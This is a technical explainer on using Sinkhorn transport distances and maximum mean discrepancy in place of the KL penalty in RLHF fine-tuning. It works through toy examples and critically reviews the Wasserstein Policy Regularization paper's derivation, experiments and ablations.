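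Each round takes about d² operations, which run well in parallel on graphics processors. When distances are long, exp(−λC) can become too small for a computer to represent. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by working with logarithms throughout, and reports that 10 to 20 rounds are more than enough at moderate smoothing.

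The entropy term also makes the optimal policy change less abruptly. The policy divides q(j) among tokens i in proportion to exp(λ · (r(i)/β − C(i, j))), instead of sending all of it to one token. With the earlier rewards, β = 1 and λ = 10, it assigns probability 0.21 to "cat", 0.63 to "kitten", 0.16 to "table" and almost none to "dog". Song and colleagues found that a larger λ slowed training but led to a better final policy.

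Both versions of the distance still compare next tokens after the same prefix. If "cats" and "dogs" are 0.5 apart, a policy that mostly answers "dogs and cats" where the reference mostly answers "cats and dogs" gets a penalty of 0.40 at the first token, though the meaning hasn't changed. Transport between whole responses could avoid this, but a trainer can only sample responses, not list them all with their probabilities. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) shows that the error of exact transport estimated from n samples in d dimensions scales as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more. The paper also proves that smoothing the transport with an entropy term improves the rate to 1/√n, with a constant that depends on the amount of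 smoothing.

### Dual variables as prices

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a penalty for each sampled token, whereas W is one number for a whole distribution. Linear programming supplies the missing prices, because the same distance is also the answer to a maximisation problem:

W(p, q) = maximum of Σ φ(i) · p(i) + Σ ψ(j) · q(j), subject to φ(i) + ψ(j) ≤ C(i, j) for all i and j

The dual variables φ and ψ can be read as the prices of a haulier who charges ψ(j) per unit to collect probability at token j and φ(i) per unit to deliver it at token i. Customers will pay no more in total for a trip than it would cost them to make it themselves. Under this limit, the most the haulier can earn equals the cost of the cheapest transport plan.

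Feydy and colleagues prove that the dual variables of the smoothed problem are its gradient, so φ(i) has the same role as f′(u) has for an f-divergence, and the trainer deducts β · φ(i) when the policy samples token i. For policy A, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat", so at β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.02 larger. For policy B, φ is 1.0 higher for "table" than for "cat", so the deduction is 0.10 larger. Under KL, the deduction is 0.57 larger in both cases.

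Without the entropy term, tokens that keep their probability can have a range of valid prices. For policy A, φ("table") could be anything from 0.8 below φ("cat") to 1.0 above it. The entropy term narrows this to a single set of prices, up to a shared constant, and the Sinkhorn algorithm has already computed them:

φ(i) = (1/λ) · log u(i)

Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, which is probably a misprint. The plus sign follows from the dual problem in the same paper, and a minus sign would turn the penalty for overusing a word into a bonus.

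The shared constant does not affect the choice of the current token. But the current token also influences which prefixes come later, and to account for this the trainer needs the distances at later positions. These distances include the ψ terms as well as the φ terms, so summing φ over later tokens is not enough.

### Blurring, shrinking and the debiased divergence

The Sinkhorn distance from a distribution to itself is generally not zero, and the reference is not even the distribution with the smallest penalty. To see which distribution is, set all the rewards to zero. The best policy then becomes

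p(i) = Σ q(j) · K(i, j) / Σₖ K(k, j)

where the outer sum runs over j. Each token's reference probability spreads over its neighbours, and close neighbours receive the most. The result is a blurred copy of the reference:

| λ | cat | kitten | dog | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At λ = 10, the penalty moves a tenth of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", even though no reward favours the change. This blur shrinks as λ times the distance between neighbouring tokens grows. It is negligible at λ = 100 because the closest pair is 0.2 apart, but it would be considerable if the closest tokens were 0.01 apart.

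Many authors replace the plain entropy term in the cost with (1/λ) · KL(P ‖ p × q), where p × q is the coupling that draws the two tokens independently. This reverses the error, making the minimiser narrower than the reference. At λ = 10 it gives "cat" 0.91, "kitten" 0, "dog" 0.04 and "table" 0.05. With enough smoothing, all the probability ends up on the most central token, here "cat". *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* (Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort, 2020) derives both errors for normal distributions with variance σ² and squared distance as the cost. Writing ε for 1/λ, plain entropy gives a variance of σ² + ε/2, and the KL term gives σ² − ε/2, or a single point if that is not positive.

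The paper also cites an identity that explains the contrast. The version with plain entropy equals the other version minus H(p)/λ, plus terms that don't depend on the policy. Using plain entropy therefore also rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Some trainers add such a bonus deliberately, but here it is built into the distance, so changing λ changes both the bonus and the distance.

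The debiased Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the cost of comparing each distribution with itself:

S(p, q) = W_λ(p, q) − ½ · W_λ(p, p) − ½ · W_λ(q, q)

S is zero when the policy equals the reference, and both kinds of entropy give the same S because the extra terms cancel. Feydy and colleagues prove that, if exp(−λC) is a positive definite kernel, S is never negative and the reference is its only minimiser. Costs based on Euclidean distance between distinct points meet this condition, as do the four-token costs above. A handwritten or truncated cost table may not meet it.

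The correction takes little computation. The term that compares the reference with itself doesn't depend on the policy, so it drops out of the gradient. The term that compares the policy with itself is symmetric, and an algorithm that exploits this converges in about three rounds. The penalty on a token becomes its φ from the comparison with the reference minus its φ from the policy's comparison with itself.

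### Transport in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers used these tools to train simulated robots and game-playing agents well before anyone applied them to language models. Their methods mostly limit how far the policy moves in one update, as a moving trust region does, rather than how far it moves from a fixed reference. They are usually compared with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that uses KL to limit each update.

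*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) compares policies by their behaviour instead of their action probabilities. It summarises each run of a policy as a point, such as the agent's final position or total reward, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' distributions of points. KL is hard to use here because many different runs can give the same point and the resulting probabilities are unknown. The dual variables of the Wasserstein distance become learned functions that score a run by how typical it is of one policy and not the other, and the trainer adds these scores to the reward.

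A negative weight on the distance keeps the new policy close to the old one. The method beat TRPO on all six simulated control tasks in the paper, over five random seeds. But the summary for those tasks was just the sequence of actions, so the experiments do little to test comparing behaviour at a higher level. With a positive weight, the distance drives the policy away from what it has already tried. This exploring version was the only method tested that reached the goal in both of the tasks where heading straight for it led to a wall.

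Moskovitz and colleagues (2021) avoided solving a transport problem at every step. According to Song and colleagues, the method replaces the Wasserstein distance with its second-order approximation near the current policy. This gives a natural gradient, an update direction that accounts for how much each parameter change alters the policy's behaviour. A natural gradient can also be derived from KL, which measures that change differently.

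Song and colleagues went back to exact updates, using the formula derived above. Their example is a corridor in which an agent can go left, go right or pick something up. They set the distance between left and right at 1, and the distance from either to picking up at 4. With a Wasserstein limit of 1, the agent can switch from left to right in several places in one update, but with a KL limit of 1 it can switch in only one place. The two limits are in different units, so equal values aren't equally strict, which may explain part of the difference.

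They also prove that no update makes the policy worse when the advantages are exact, and that the policy converges to the best one if β shrinks to zero. In Taxi, where the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger, the Wasserstein method succeeded 75% of the time and TRPO never did. Because TRPO always failed, this result is weak evidence about the choice of distance, and the difference was much smaller in the Chain comparison, which changed only the distance. PPO did best on Acrobot, another task, in which the agent has to swing the free end of a two-link pendulum above a set height.

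Distances between actions are easy to choose in problems like these because there are only a few actions, or because the actions are physical quantities such as the force on a joint. Song and colleagues picked a distance for each task. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and no obvious distance between them.

RLHF can also use optimal transport without defining a distance between tokens. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to score how harmful each answer is, then compare the distribution of the policy's scores with that of the reference's. The scores are numbers, so subtracting them gives the distance. They aim to shift the whole distribution towards lower harm, not just the average, and use the Sinkhorn algorithm to compute the gradient. They keep the KL penalty on the text.

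Developers of image generators have adopted a Wasserstein penalty more directly. A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image by following a velocity field, a rule for how the picture should change at each moment. The penalty is the average squared difference between the fine-tuned model's velocities and those of the reference. It is called Wasserstein-2 regularisation, after the version of the distance that squares the length of each move. Computing it doesn't require solving a transport problem. Starting both models from the same noise pairs each image from one with an image from the other. This pairing is a valid coupling, though not necessarily the optimal one, and similar velocities keep the paired images close.

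*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of this penalty from sample to sample. The method, ADRPO, sets the coefficient to a base value minus the sample's advantage, so better images get a weaker penalty. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a 2-billion-parameter model, with a reward that automatically scores how well an image matches its prompt. An earlier method with a fixed Wasserstein-2 penalty raised the score from 29.3 to 31.4 but reduced the diversity of the images from 5.1 to 3.9. ADRPO reached 33.0 and kept diversity at 5.1. It also changed how the reward enters the loss, so the adaptive penalty may not explain all of the improvement. For language models, Fan and colleagues used ADRPO with KL instead of a Wasserstein distance.

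## Wasserstein Policy Regularization: the method and its results

Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR) replaces the KL divergence in RLHF with the Sinkhorn distance between the policy's and the reference policy's next-token probabilities. Na and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 and believe it is the first such penalty applied to a language model's tokens in reinforcement learning. A small model trained with WPR beat one trained with KL in about 60% of comparisons, but the lead was smaller with a larger model. The derivation has a gap, and the experimental settings may make the penalty behave much like KL.

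### One training step

WPR computes the cost matrix once, before training, from the Euclidean distances between the supervised fine-tuned model's token embeddings. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a full matrix would have some 65 billion entries. WPR keeps only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other pairs as infinitely far apart.

Each step of PPO then runs as follows:

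1. The policy generates responses, and both models compute next-token probabilities at every prefix.
2. At each prefix, the trainer keeps the 128 likeliest tokens under each model, plus the token that the policy sampled. It merges the rest into a single dummy entry, which leaves at most 258 entries.
3. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the scaling factors u(i) and v(j) for these entries, with λ at 100.
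4. The trainer turns the sampled token's u into its dual variable φ and deducts β · φ from the reward at that position.
5. PPO updates the policy on the reward that remains.

The Sinkhorn algorithm stops when φ changes by less than 0.0001 between rounds, or after 10 rounds for summaries and 50 for dialogue. The training command that Na and colleagues released for summaries uses the same settings, with β at 0.05.

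The truncation keeps WPR nearly as fast as KL. On four A100 graphics processors, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours with WPR and 4.48 hours with KL, a difference of 2.5%. Memory use increased more, from a peak of 64 gigabytes on one processor to 79, and the stored cost matrix accounts for 12.8 of the extra 15 gigabytes. The size of the matrix depends on the vocabulary, not the size of the model, so it takes up a smaller share of memory as models grow.

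### The dual variable as a penalty

At a single prefix, the Sinkhorn distance equals

W = Σ φ(i) · p(i) + Σ ψ(j) · q(j)

where φ and ψ are the best dual variables, p is the policy and q is the reference. The φ term is the average of φ under the policy, so a trainer can estimate it from sampled tokens. Na and colleagues drop the ψ term as a constant and conclude that maximising the reward minus β · φ is equivalent to maximising it minus β · W.

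The ψ term changes with the policy because ψ(j) does, even though the reference probabilities q(j) are fixed. In the earlier example with "cat" and "kitten", the reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the cost is 0.2 and λ is 10. The ψ term is 0.004 when the policy equals the reference and 0.118 when the policy swaps the two probabilities.

At a fixed prefix, the penalty nevertheless gives the right gradient. The distance is the maximum, over all φ and ψ, of an expression in which the policy's probabilities appear only in Σ φ(i) · p(i). When the policy changes a little, the best φ and ψ change too, but small movements around a maximum have no first-order effect on its value. This is the envelope theorem. Only the direct effect remains:

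∇W = Σ φ(i) · ∇p(i) = Σ p(i) · φ(i) · ∇log p(i)

PPO treats the penalty as a fixed number, so it follows exactly this gradient. In the example with swapped probabilities, the formula gives a drop in distance of 0.0041 when the probability of "kitten" is lowered from 0.90 to 0.89, and the actual drop is 0.0040. Treating the penalty as fixed is correct for φ, but it gives the wrong gradient when the penalty is f(u)/u for most f-divergences.

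The equivalence fails over whole responses because a token's penalty should also include the expected distances at later positions, and averaging the later φ values leaves out the ψ term of those distances. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which steers a frozen model by adjusting the vectors from which it computes token scores, points out the corresponding extra term in the gradient of KL over a response.

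Suppose the policy swaps "cat" and "kitten", as above, after one opening word and agrees with the reference after another. The Sinkhorn distances are 0.096 and −0.040 (the entropy term can make them negative), so the penalty for the opening word that leads to the swap should be 0.136β larger than for the other. The averages of φ are −0.022 and −0.044, so WPR makes the penalty only 0.022β larger, about a sixth of the right amount. Even this figure is partly arbitrary, because φ is fixed only up to a shared constant, which depends on the Sinkhorn algorithm's starting values.

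The trainer could repair this by deducting

β · [ φ(sampled token) + Σ ψ(j) · q(j) ]

at each position. The added sum is the same for every possible token at that position, so it doesn't affect the choice there, and the average deduction becomes β times the distance. The repair would need almost no extra computation, since ψ(j) is (1/λ) · log v(j) and the algorithm already computes v. The published experiments don't test how much the missing term affects training.

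The paper prints a minus sign in the formula for φ in the proposition, in the last line of its proof and in the algorithm for computing the penalty, but the same proof defines u(i) as exp(λ · φ(i)), which requires a plus sign. The error would matter if the code had it too. The instructions Na and colleagues released with the code give the settings but not the formula, so they don't show which sign the code uses. The results suggest that the code has the right sign, because the measured WPR penalty rises with the KL penalty during training, and a penalty with the wrong sign should fall.

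### The effect of stopping after ten rounds

The penalty also depends on how long the Sinkhorn algorithm runs. The algorithm connects two tokens through K(i, j) = exp(−λ · C(i, j)), which is tiny when the tokens are far apart. In the early rounds, it therefore corrects each token's row and column as if the other token didn't exist. If every u and v starts at 1, then after k rounds

φ(i) = (1/λ) · [ log p(i) + (k − 1) · log( p(i)/q(i) ) ]

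This formula does not include the distance between tokens. Its second part is the ordinary KL penalty for token i multiplied by (k − 1)/λ, which is 0.09 for ten rounds at λ = 100. The gap in φ between the two tokens grows with each round, and the distance between them begins to limit the penalty only when the gap is about as large as that distance.

The table gives the gap in φ between "kitten" and "cat" at λ = 100, when the policy has swapped their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Each row assumes a different distance between the two words.

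| Distance | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | Run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 3.6 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 3.62 |
| Infinite | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.30 | No limit |

After ten rounds, the penalty is lower for the pair at distance 0.2 but the same for all the other pairs. After five rounds, it barely depends on distance.

How much this matters depends on how far apart real tokens are. Na and colleagues report that the ten most likely next tokens in their summaries are on average 3.6 to 3.8 apart. If the cost matrix uses the same units, a typical pair would need more than 80 rounds in this example before its distance had any effect, and more still if the policy had moved less. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−360) is zero, so no number of rounds would be enough. Some pairs, such as "fair" and "Fair", may be much closer than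 average, and a lower penalty is most useful for those. So at these settings, WPR may be close to a scaled KL penalty that is reduced for near-identical tokens.

The last row of the table covers two tokens outside each other's 512 neighbours. No transport plan can move probability between them directly, so the exact distance is infinite unless the dummy entry provides another route, and the paper doesn't give the dummy entry's costs. Na and colleagues say that one advantage of transport is that the distance stays finite when the policy uses tokens that the reference excludes. This is true of transport with finite costs, but not of the truncated version.

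One benefit of infinite costs is that they remove the upper limit on the penalty for a meaningless string. For a token with no neighbours among the candidates, WPR's penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The truncation may therefore restore some of KL's protection against text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

### Win rates with Gemma-2B

The main experiments train Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to answer users in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). A fifth of each dataset went to supervised fine-tuning, two fifths to the reward model and two fifths to PPO. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model. PPO made one update per batch, so its clipping had no effect and only the penalty restrained the policy.

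For each divergence, Na and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.0001 and 0.5 and reported the best model. They then had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts, and repeated this five times. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the supervised fine-tuned model (SFT) and against the policy trained with KL.

| Penalty | TL;DR: vs SFT | TL;DR: vs KL | HH-RLHF: vs SFT | HH-RLHF: vs KL |
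|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| WPR | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

WPR ranks first in every column. With 250 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 0.6 is about 0.06, so the random choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either lead over KL. WPR's lead over chi-squared on TL;DR is less certain. Their win rates against SFT (0.924 and 0.904) differ by less than the margin of error, and their win rates against KL differ by about one and a half standard errors.

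The judge could also declare a tie. Every reported win rate corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 250, so ties probably didn't count as half a win. If they counted as losses, WPR's lead over KL is larger than it appears from these rates.

These margins cover only the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. Reinforcement learning can also produce noticeably different policies from different random seeds, but the paper reports one selected model per method and no spread across training runs. WPR also had more settings to adjust. Na and colleagues chose λ by experiment and used a different maximum number of Sinkhorn rounds for each dataset, whereas for KL they tuned only β. They chose a β of 0.005 for KL on TL;DR, and the nearest other values they tried were 0.001 and 0.01, so an untested value in that range could give a somewhat better KL policy.

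GPT-4o is a reasonable but imperfect judge of summaries, and the paper has no human ratings. It also does not track a more reliable reward as the policy moves away from the reference, which Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The win rates therefore show that WPR produced better final policies by GPT-4o's judgement, but they are not direct evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

### The f-divergence baselines

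The poor scores of most other divergences are weak evidence about the divergences themselves, because Na and colleagues deducted β · f(u)/u from the reward, which gives the right gradient only for reverse KL. In the earlier calculation for policy A, this faulty penalty pushed the policy further from the reference under forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, the α-divergence and total variation, the four methods that lost badly to KL on TL;DR. Chi-squared, for which the fault was milder in that example, did slightly better than KL.

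Na and colleagues attribute the failures to exploding probability ratios that destabilise training. For total variation, the divergence itself can't be the cause, because its correct penalty, f′(u), stays between −½ and ½. The penalty they used, ½ · abs(1 − 1/u), grows without limit as u approaches zero.

The gradient error doesn't fully explain the results. The order is quite different on HH-RLHF, where forward KL beats reverse KL and chi-squared does worst against it. Forward KL's tuned β there was only 0.0001, so it may have done well by restraining the policy very little. Still, the table can't support the claim that WPR is better than f-divergences in general. The gradient error doesn't undermine the comparison with reverse KL, and if anything the missing ψ term puts WPR at a disadvantage.

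WPR trained stably on HH-RLHF over a wide range of β, while the f-divergences did so only in narrow ranges. A penalty that is easier to tune would be useful even if its best result were no better. But the same caution applies here, because the faulty gradients may account for much of the f-divergences' instability.

### Other models and tasks

The advantage over KL is smaller with other models. WPR won 0.532 of its comparisons against KL with Gemma-7B on TL;DR, and 0.560 with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on HH-RLHF. Allowing for the margin of error, the range is 0.47 to 0.59 for Gemma-7B and just under 0.50 to 0.62 for Qwen, so both ranges include an even split. Both results favour WPR, but neither would be convincing alone.

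The drop from 0.608 to 0.532 between the two sizes of Gemma could also be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the benefit shrinks with scale. A 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the experiments don't show what would happen in the models that companies deploy.

On MT-Bench, the Gemma-2B policies trained on HH-RLHF scored as follows out of ten:

| Penalty | MT-Bench score |
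|---|---|
| WPR | 4.272 |
| α = 0.5 | 4.256 |
| Forward KL | 4.247 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.197 |
| Chi-squared | 4.144 |
| Total variation | 4.072 |
| Reverse KL | 4.000 |

Here reverse KL comes last, behind divergences that it beat in direct comparisons on HH-RLHF. WPR's 0.016-point lead over the α-divergence is too small to be meaningful. Its lead over reverse KL is larger, at 0.27 points, but every other alternative also scored above reverse KL, including ones with faulty gradients. Similarity of meaning can't explain those scores, so it need not explain WPR's.

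Na and colleagues also trained CodeGemma-7B to write Python programs for the APPS benchmark. Programs earned more reward for passing more of their unit tests, and lost reward for crashing or failing to compile. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.12 | 4.86 | 1.48 | 7.84 |
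| KL | 24.00 | 5.28 | 1.76 | 8.32 |
| WPR | 24.78 | 5.75 | 1.92 | 8.79 |

WPR solved about 24 more problems than KL, which solved 24 more than SFT. The improvement appears at every level of difficulty, although without repeated training runs it could still be partly luck. The gain is unlikely to come from better protection against a faulty reward, because this experiment has no learned reward model and passing more tests is close to what the developer wants. More likely, WPR let the policy move further towards programs that work. A weaker KL penalty might do the same, and the paper doesn't give the β values for this task.

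### Ablations

The ablations change one setting at a time for Gemma-2B on TL;DR. The table gives the win rate against KL, which is 0.608 with the default settings.

| Change from the default | Win rate vs KL |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance instead of Euclidean | 0.644 |
| 256 neighbours instead of 512 | 0.572 |
| 64 likeliest tokens instead of 128 | 0.528 |
| 256 likeliest tokens | 0.584 |
| λ = 10 instead of 100 | 0.552 |
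| λ = 50 | 0.564 |
| λ = 200 | 0.612 |
| 5 Sinkhorn rounds instead of 10 | 0.328 |
| 30 Sinkhorn rounds | 0.536 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so most of the differences from 0.608 could be due to chance. The more informative result is that every variant scores above 0.5 except the run with five Sinkhorn rounds, which does much worse than KL.

Na and colleagues attribute that drop to insufficient convergence. A weaker penalty might be part of the reason. In the formula for the early rounds, the KL-like part of the penalty has a weight of (k − 1)/λ after k rounds, so going from ten rounds to five cuts it from 0.09 to 0.04. But doubling λ to 200 cuts it to 0.045 and did no harm, so unless β was adjusted in that run, a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation.

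The log p(i) part of the formula may also contribute. If the reward favours no token, the policy settles where φ is the same for every token, which happens when p(i) is proportional to q(i) raised to the power (k − 1)/k. This flattens the reference as much as sampling from it at a temperature of k/(k − 1) would. The temperature is 1.25 for five rounds, 1.11 for ten and 1.03 for thirty, and it doesn't depend on λ. Fewer rounds therefore push the policy towards more random text. It is unclear whether this is strong enough to explain a win rate of 0.328, because the reward has the opposite effect.

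If 10 rounds were enough for convergence, 30 should give the same penalties and about the same score. The score with 30 rounds, 0.536, is lower, but only by about one and a half standard errors. Na and colleagues plot the change in φ from round to round on HH-RLHF and report that it stabilises. That experiment allowed up to 50 rounds, so the plot doesn't show that 10 are enough on TL;DR.

The paper's main text attributes the lower scores at small λ to an overly sharp coupling, but its appendix attributes them to an overly soft one. The appendix is right, since a smaller λ gives the entropy term more weight.

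Another experiment varied which model's embeddings were used to compute the distances between tokens. Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B share a vocabulary, so distances from either model's embeddings can be used to train the other. All win rates in the table are against Gemma-2B trained with KL.

| Policy trained with WPR | Costs from Gemma-2B | Costs from Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.608 | 0.556 |
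| Gemma-7B | 0.684 | 0.712 |

Gemma-7B trained with KL scored 0.668 against this opponent. Each policy did best with its own embeddings, and Na and colleagues suggest that a policy is best suited to the distances it learned itself. However, the differences within each row are small enough to be due to chance. The smaller policy gained no measurable benefit from the larger model's embeddings, although these might be expected to represent meaning better.

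None of these experiments isolates the effect of similarity of meaning. A direct test would shuffle the cost matrix so that each token kept a realistic set of distances, but to the wrong tokens. "Cat" might then be close to "invoice" and far from "kitten". If the shuffled penalty did as well as the original, WPR's advantage would have to come from something else, such as its overall strength or the number of Sinkhorn rounds. If the shuffled penalty did worse, that would be good evidence that the similarities matter.

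### Whether the penalty follows meaning

Na and colleagues used BERTScore to test whether the penalty reflects similarity of meaning. BERTScore rates the similarity of two texts by using contextual embeddings to match each token in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They generated responses from the reference policy and the trained policies, then computed the correlation between the responses' BERTScore and the negative of the average penalty. If the penalty reflects meaning, it should be lower when the responses are more similar, so the correlation should be positive.

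| Penalty | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| WPR | 0.216 | 0.175 |

WPR has the higher correlation on both datasets, and the gap is considerable on HH-RLHF. But by the squared correlations, the WPR penalty accounts for only about 5% of the variation in BERTScore on TL;DR and 3% on HH-RLHF. Part of the remaining variation is noise, since two responses sampled from the same model can differ a lot. BERTScore and WPR's costs also both rely on embeddings, so BERTScore isn't an independent measure of whether readers would think two responses mean the same thing.

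The two penalties are much more closely related to each other than either is to BERTScore. During training on TL;DR, their correlation was 0.917, so a linear fit on one explains 84% of the variation in the other. This correlation would be expected if the Sinkhorn algorithm stops while most tokens still receive a KL-like penalty. It could also arise if the algorithm converges fully, because a policy that moves more probability usually raises both penalties.

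The slope of the line was 0.579, with each penalty multiplied by its tuned β. Na and colleagues infer that WPR tends to be more lenient than KL. But the slope depends on the two values of β, so it describes the tuned runs, not the divergences. The slope would also be low if WPR penalised every departure less than KL did, whether or not the departure preserved the meaning.

The paper returns to the answer about fairs in Massachusetts to examine the penalties on individual tokens. At "fairs", the policy had moved probability between similar words, and the WPR penalty was small although the KL penalty was large. A few words later, at "Fair" in "Boston Fair", probability had moved towards unrelated tokens, and the WPR penalty was large. In this example, at least, WPR distinguished between these two kinds of shift in a real model, as intended.

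Na and colleagues also report that WPR produces more coherent alternatives. For each generated token in the summaries, they measured the average distance between the embeddings of the policy's ten most likely next tokens. The average was 3.59 with WPR and 3.78 with KL, a 5% difference that is well outside the margin of error. This result is partly circular, because training penalised large distances in the embedding space and the test measured distances between embeddings. Closer alternatives also aren't necessarily better. A list that contained "fair", "Fair" and "fairs" would score well while offering the policy little real choice.

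The sample answers in the paper differ in content more than in wording. In one example, a Reddit post describes a driver who blocks a tailgater at the gate of an apartment complex. The policy trained with KL invents the tailgater's age and a minor collision, while the one trained with WPR stays close to the post. In the other, an adopted user asks for a letter to their birth mother. The KL policy gives advice on how to write one, and the WPR policy writes it. GPT-4o chose the WPR answer both times, and most readers would probably agree. But it isn't obvious why a smaller penalty for synonyms would make a model invent fewer facts or follow instructions more directly, so these examples don't illustrate the proposed mechanism.

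The results above all come from the group that developed WPR, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. *OTROPE* (2026) later used transport over embeddings for evaluation rather than training. It uses labelled responses from one language model to estimate how well another would perform. The usual method reweights those responses by probability ratios, which are often so close to zero that the correction has almost no effect. *OTROPE* instead transports weight between embeddings of whole prompts and responses, so it can treat "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" as close, which WPR can't.

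## Kernel distances and comparison by classes of meaning

WPR has to run the Sinkhorn algorithm at every position of every response, and the penalty depends on when the algorithm stops. A kernel distance also accounts for similarity between tokens, but a trainer can compute it with a single formula. Instead of costs, the trainer supplies a kernel, a function k(i, j) that scores how similar tokens i and j are, with k(i, i) = 1.

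### Maximum mean discrepancy

The best-known kernel distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2007 to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes its square as three averages:

MMD² = average of k(X, X′) − 2 · average of k(X, Y) + average of k(Y, Y′)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other. For next tokens, both models compute every probability, so no sampling is necessary. With K for the table of similarities, the formula becomes

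MMD²(p, q) = (p − q)ᵀ K (p − q) = Σ (p(i) − q(i)) · K(i, j) · (p(j) − q(j))

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. The terms with i ≠ j compare different tokens, which no f-divergence does.

For the four-token example, let each similarity be one minus the transport cost: 0.8 for "cat" and "kitten", 0.5 between "dog" and either of them, and 0 between "table" and everything else. Policy A moves 0.8 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", so its squared MMD is 0.8² × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.256. Policy B moves the same amount to "table", so its squared MMD is 1.28. The policy that prefers "dog" has a squared MMD of 0.64. If all similarities between different tokens were zero, the squared MMD would be 1.28 for all three policies, and MMD would be the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities.

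The word "maximum" comes from MMD's original definition, the largest gap between a function's average values under the two distributions. The kernel limits which functions are allowed. The Wasserstein distance has a similar definition, but the trainer has to search for the function that gives the largest gap. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) explains that a property of kernels makes this search unnecessary for MMD, which leaves the formula above.

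Some tables of similarities can make the squared MMD negative, so that the penalty rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. Suppose a trainer gives "warm" and "hot" a similarity of 0.9, "hot" and "scorching" 0.9, and "warm" and "scorching" 0. If the reference always answers "hot" and the policy splits evenly between the other two words, the squared MMD is −0.3. A positive definite kernel prevents this. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, which turn a distance between embeddings into a similarity, are positive definite, and they also make MMD zero only when the two distributions are equal.

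The full table for Gemma's vocabulary would have 65 billion entries, as with transport. A trainer can avoid building it by using the dot product of two embeddings as the kernel. The squared MMD is then the squared distance between the average next-token embeddings under the two models. However, this version misses any change that leaves the average embedding unchanged.

### The penalty on a token and the best policy

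The gradient of the squared MMD gives the penalty on a sampled token i directly:

2β · Σ K(i, j) · (p(j) − q(j))

with the sum over j. A negative value is a bonus. In units of β, the penalties are:

| Token | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.32 | −1.60 |
| kitten | +0.32 | −1.28 |
| dog | 0 | −0.80 |
| table | 0 | +1.60 |

Under policy B, "kitten" gets a bonus because it is close in meaning to "cat", which the policy underuses. The KL penalty for "kitten" would be zero, since policy B and the reference use the word equally often.

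The best policy also changes more gradually than under transport. With the rewards from the transport example (1.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "kitten", 0 for "dog" and an inflated 1.9 for "table"), the optimum is:

| β | cat | kitten | dog | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |

With the transport penalty at β = 1, the policy moved all of the probability on "cat" to "kitten". Under MMD, each additional unit of probability moved adds a larger penalty than the last, so both words keep some probability.

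But MMD shares transport's main weakness. With similarities between 0 and 1, the squared MMD is at most 2, and the penalty doesn't depend on how improbable a token was under the reference. If the vocabulary also contains the meaningless string from the transport example, the best policy at β = 1 produces the string 51% of the time, compared with about seven times in a billion under KL.

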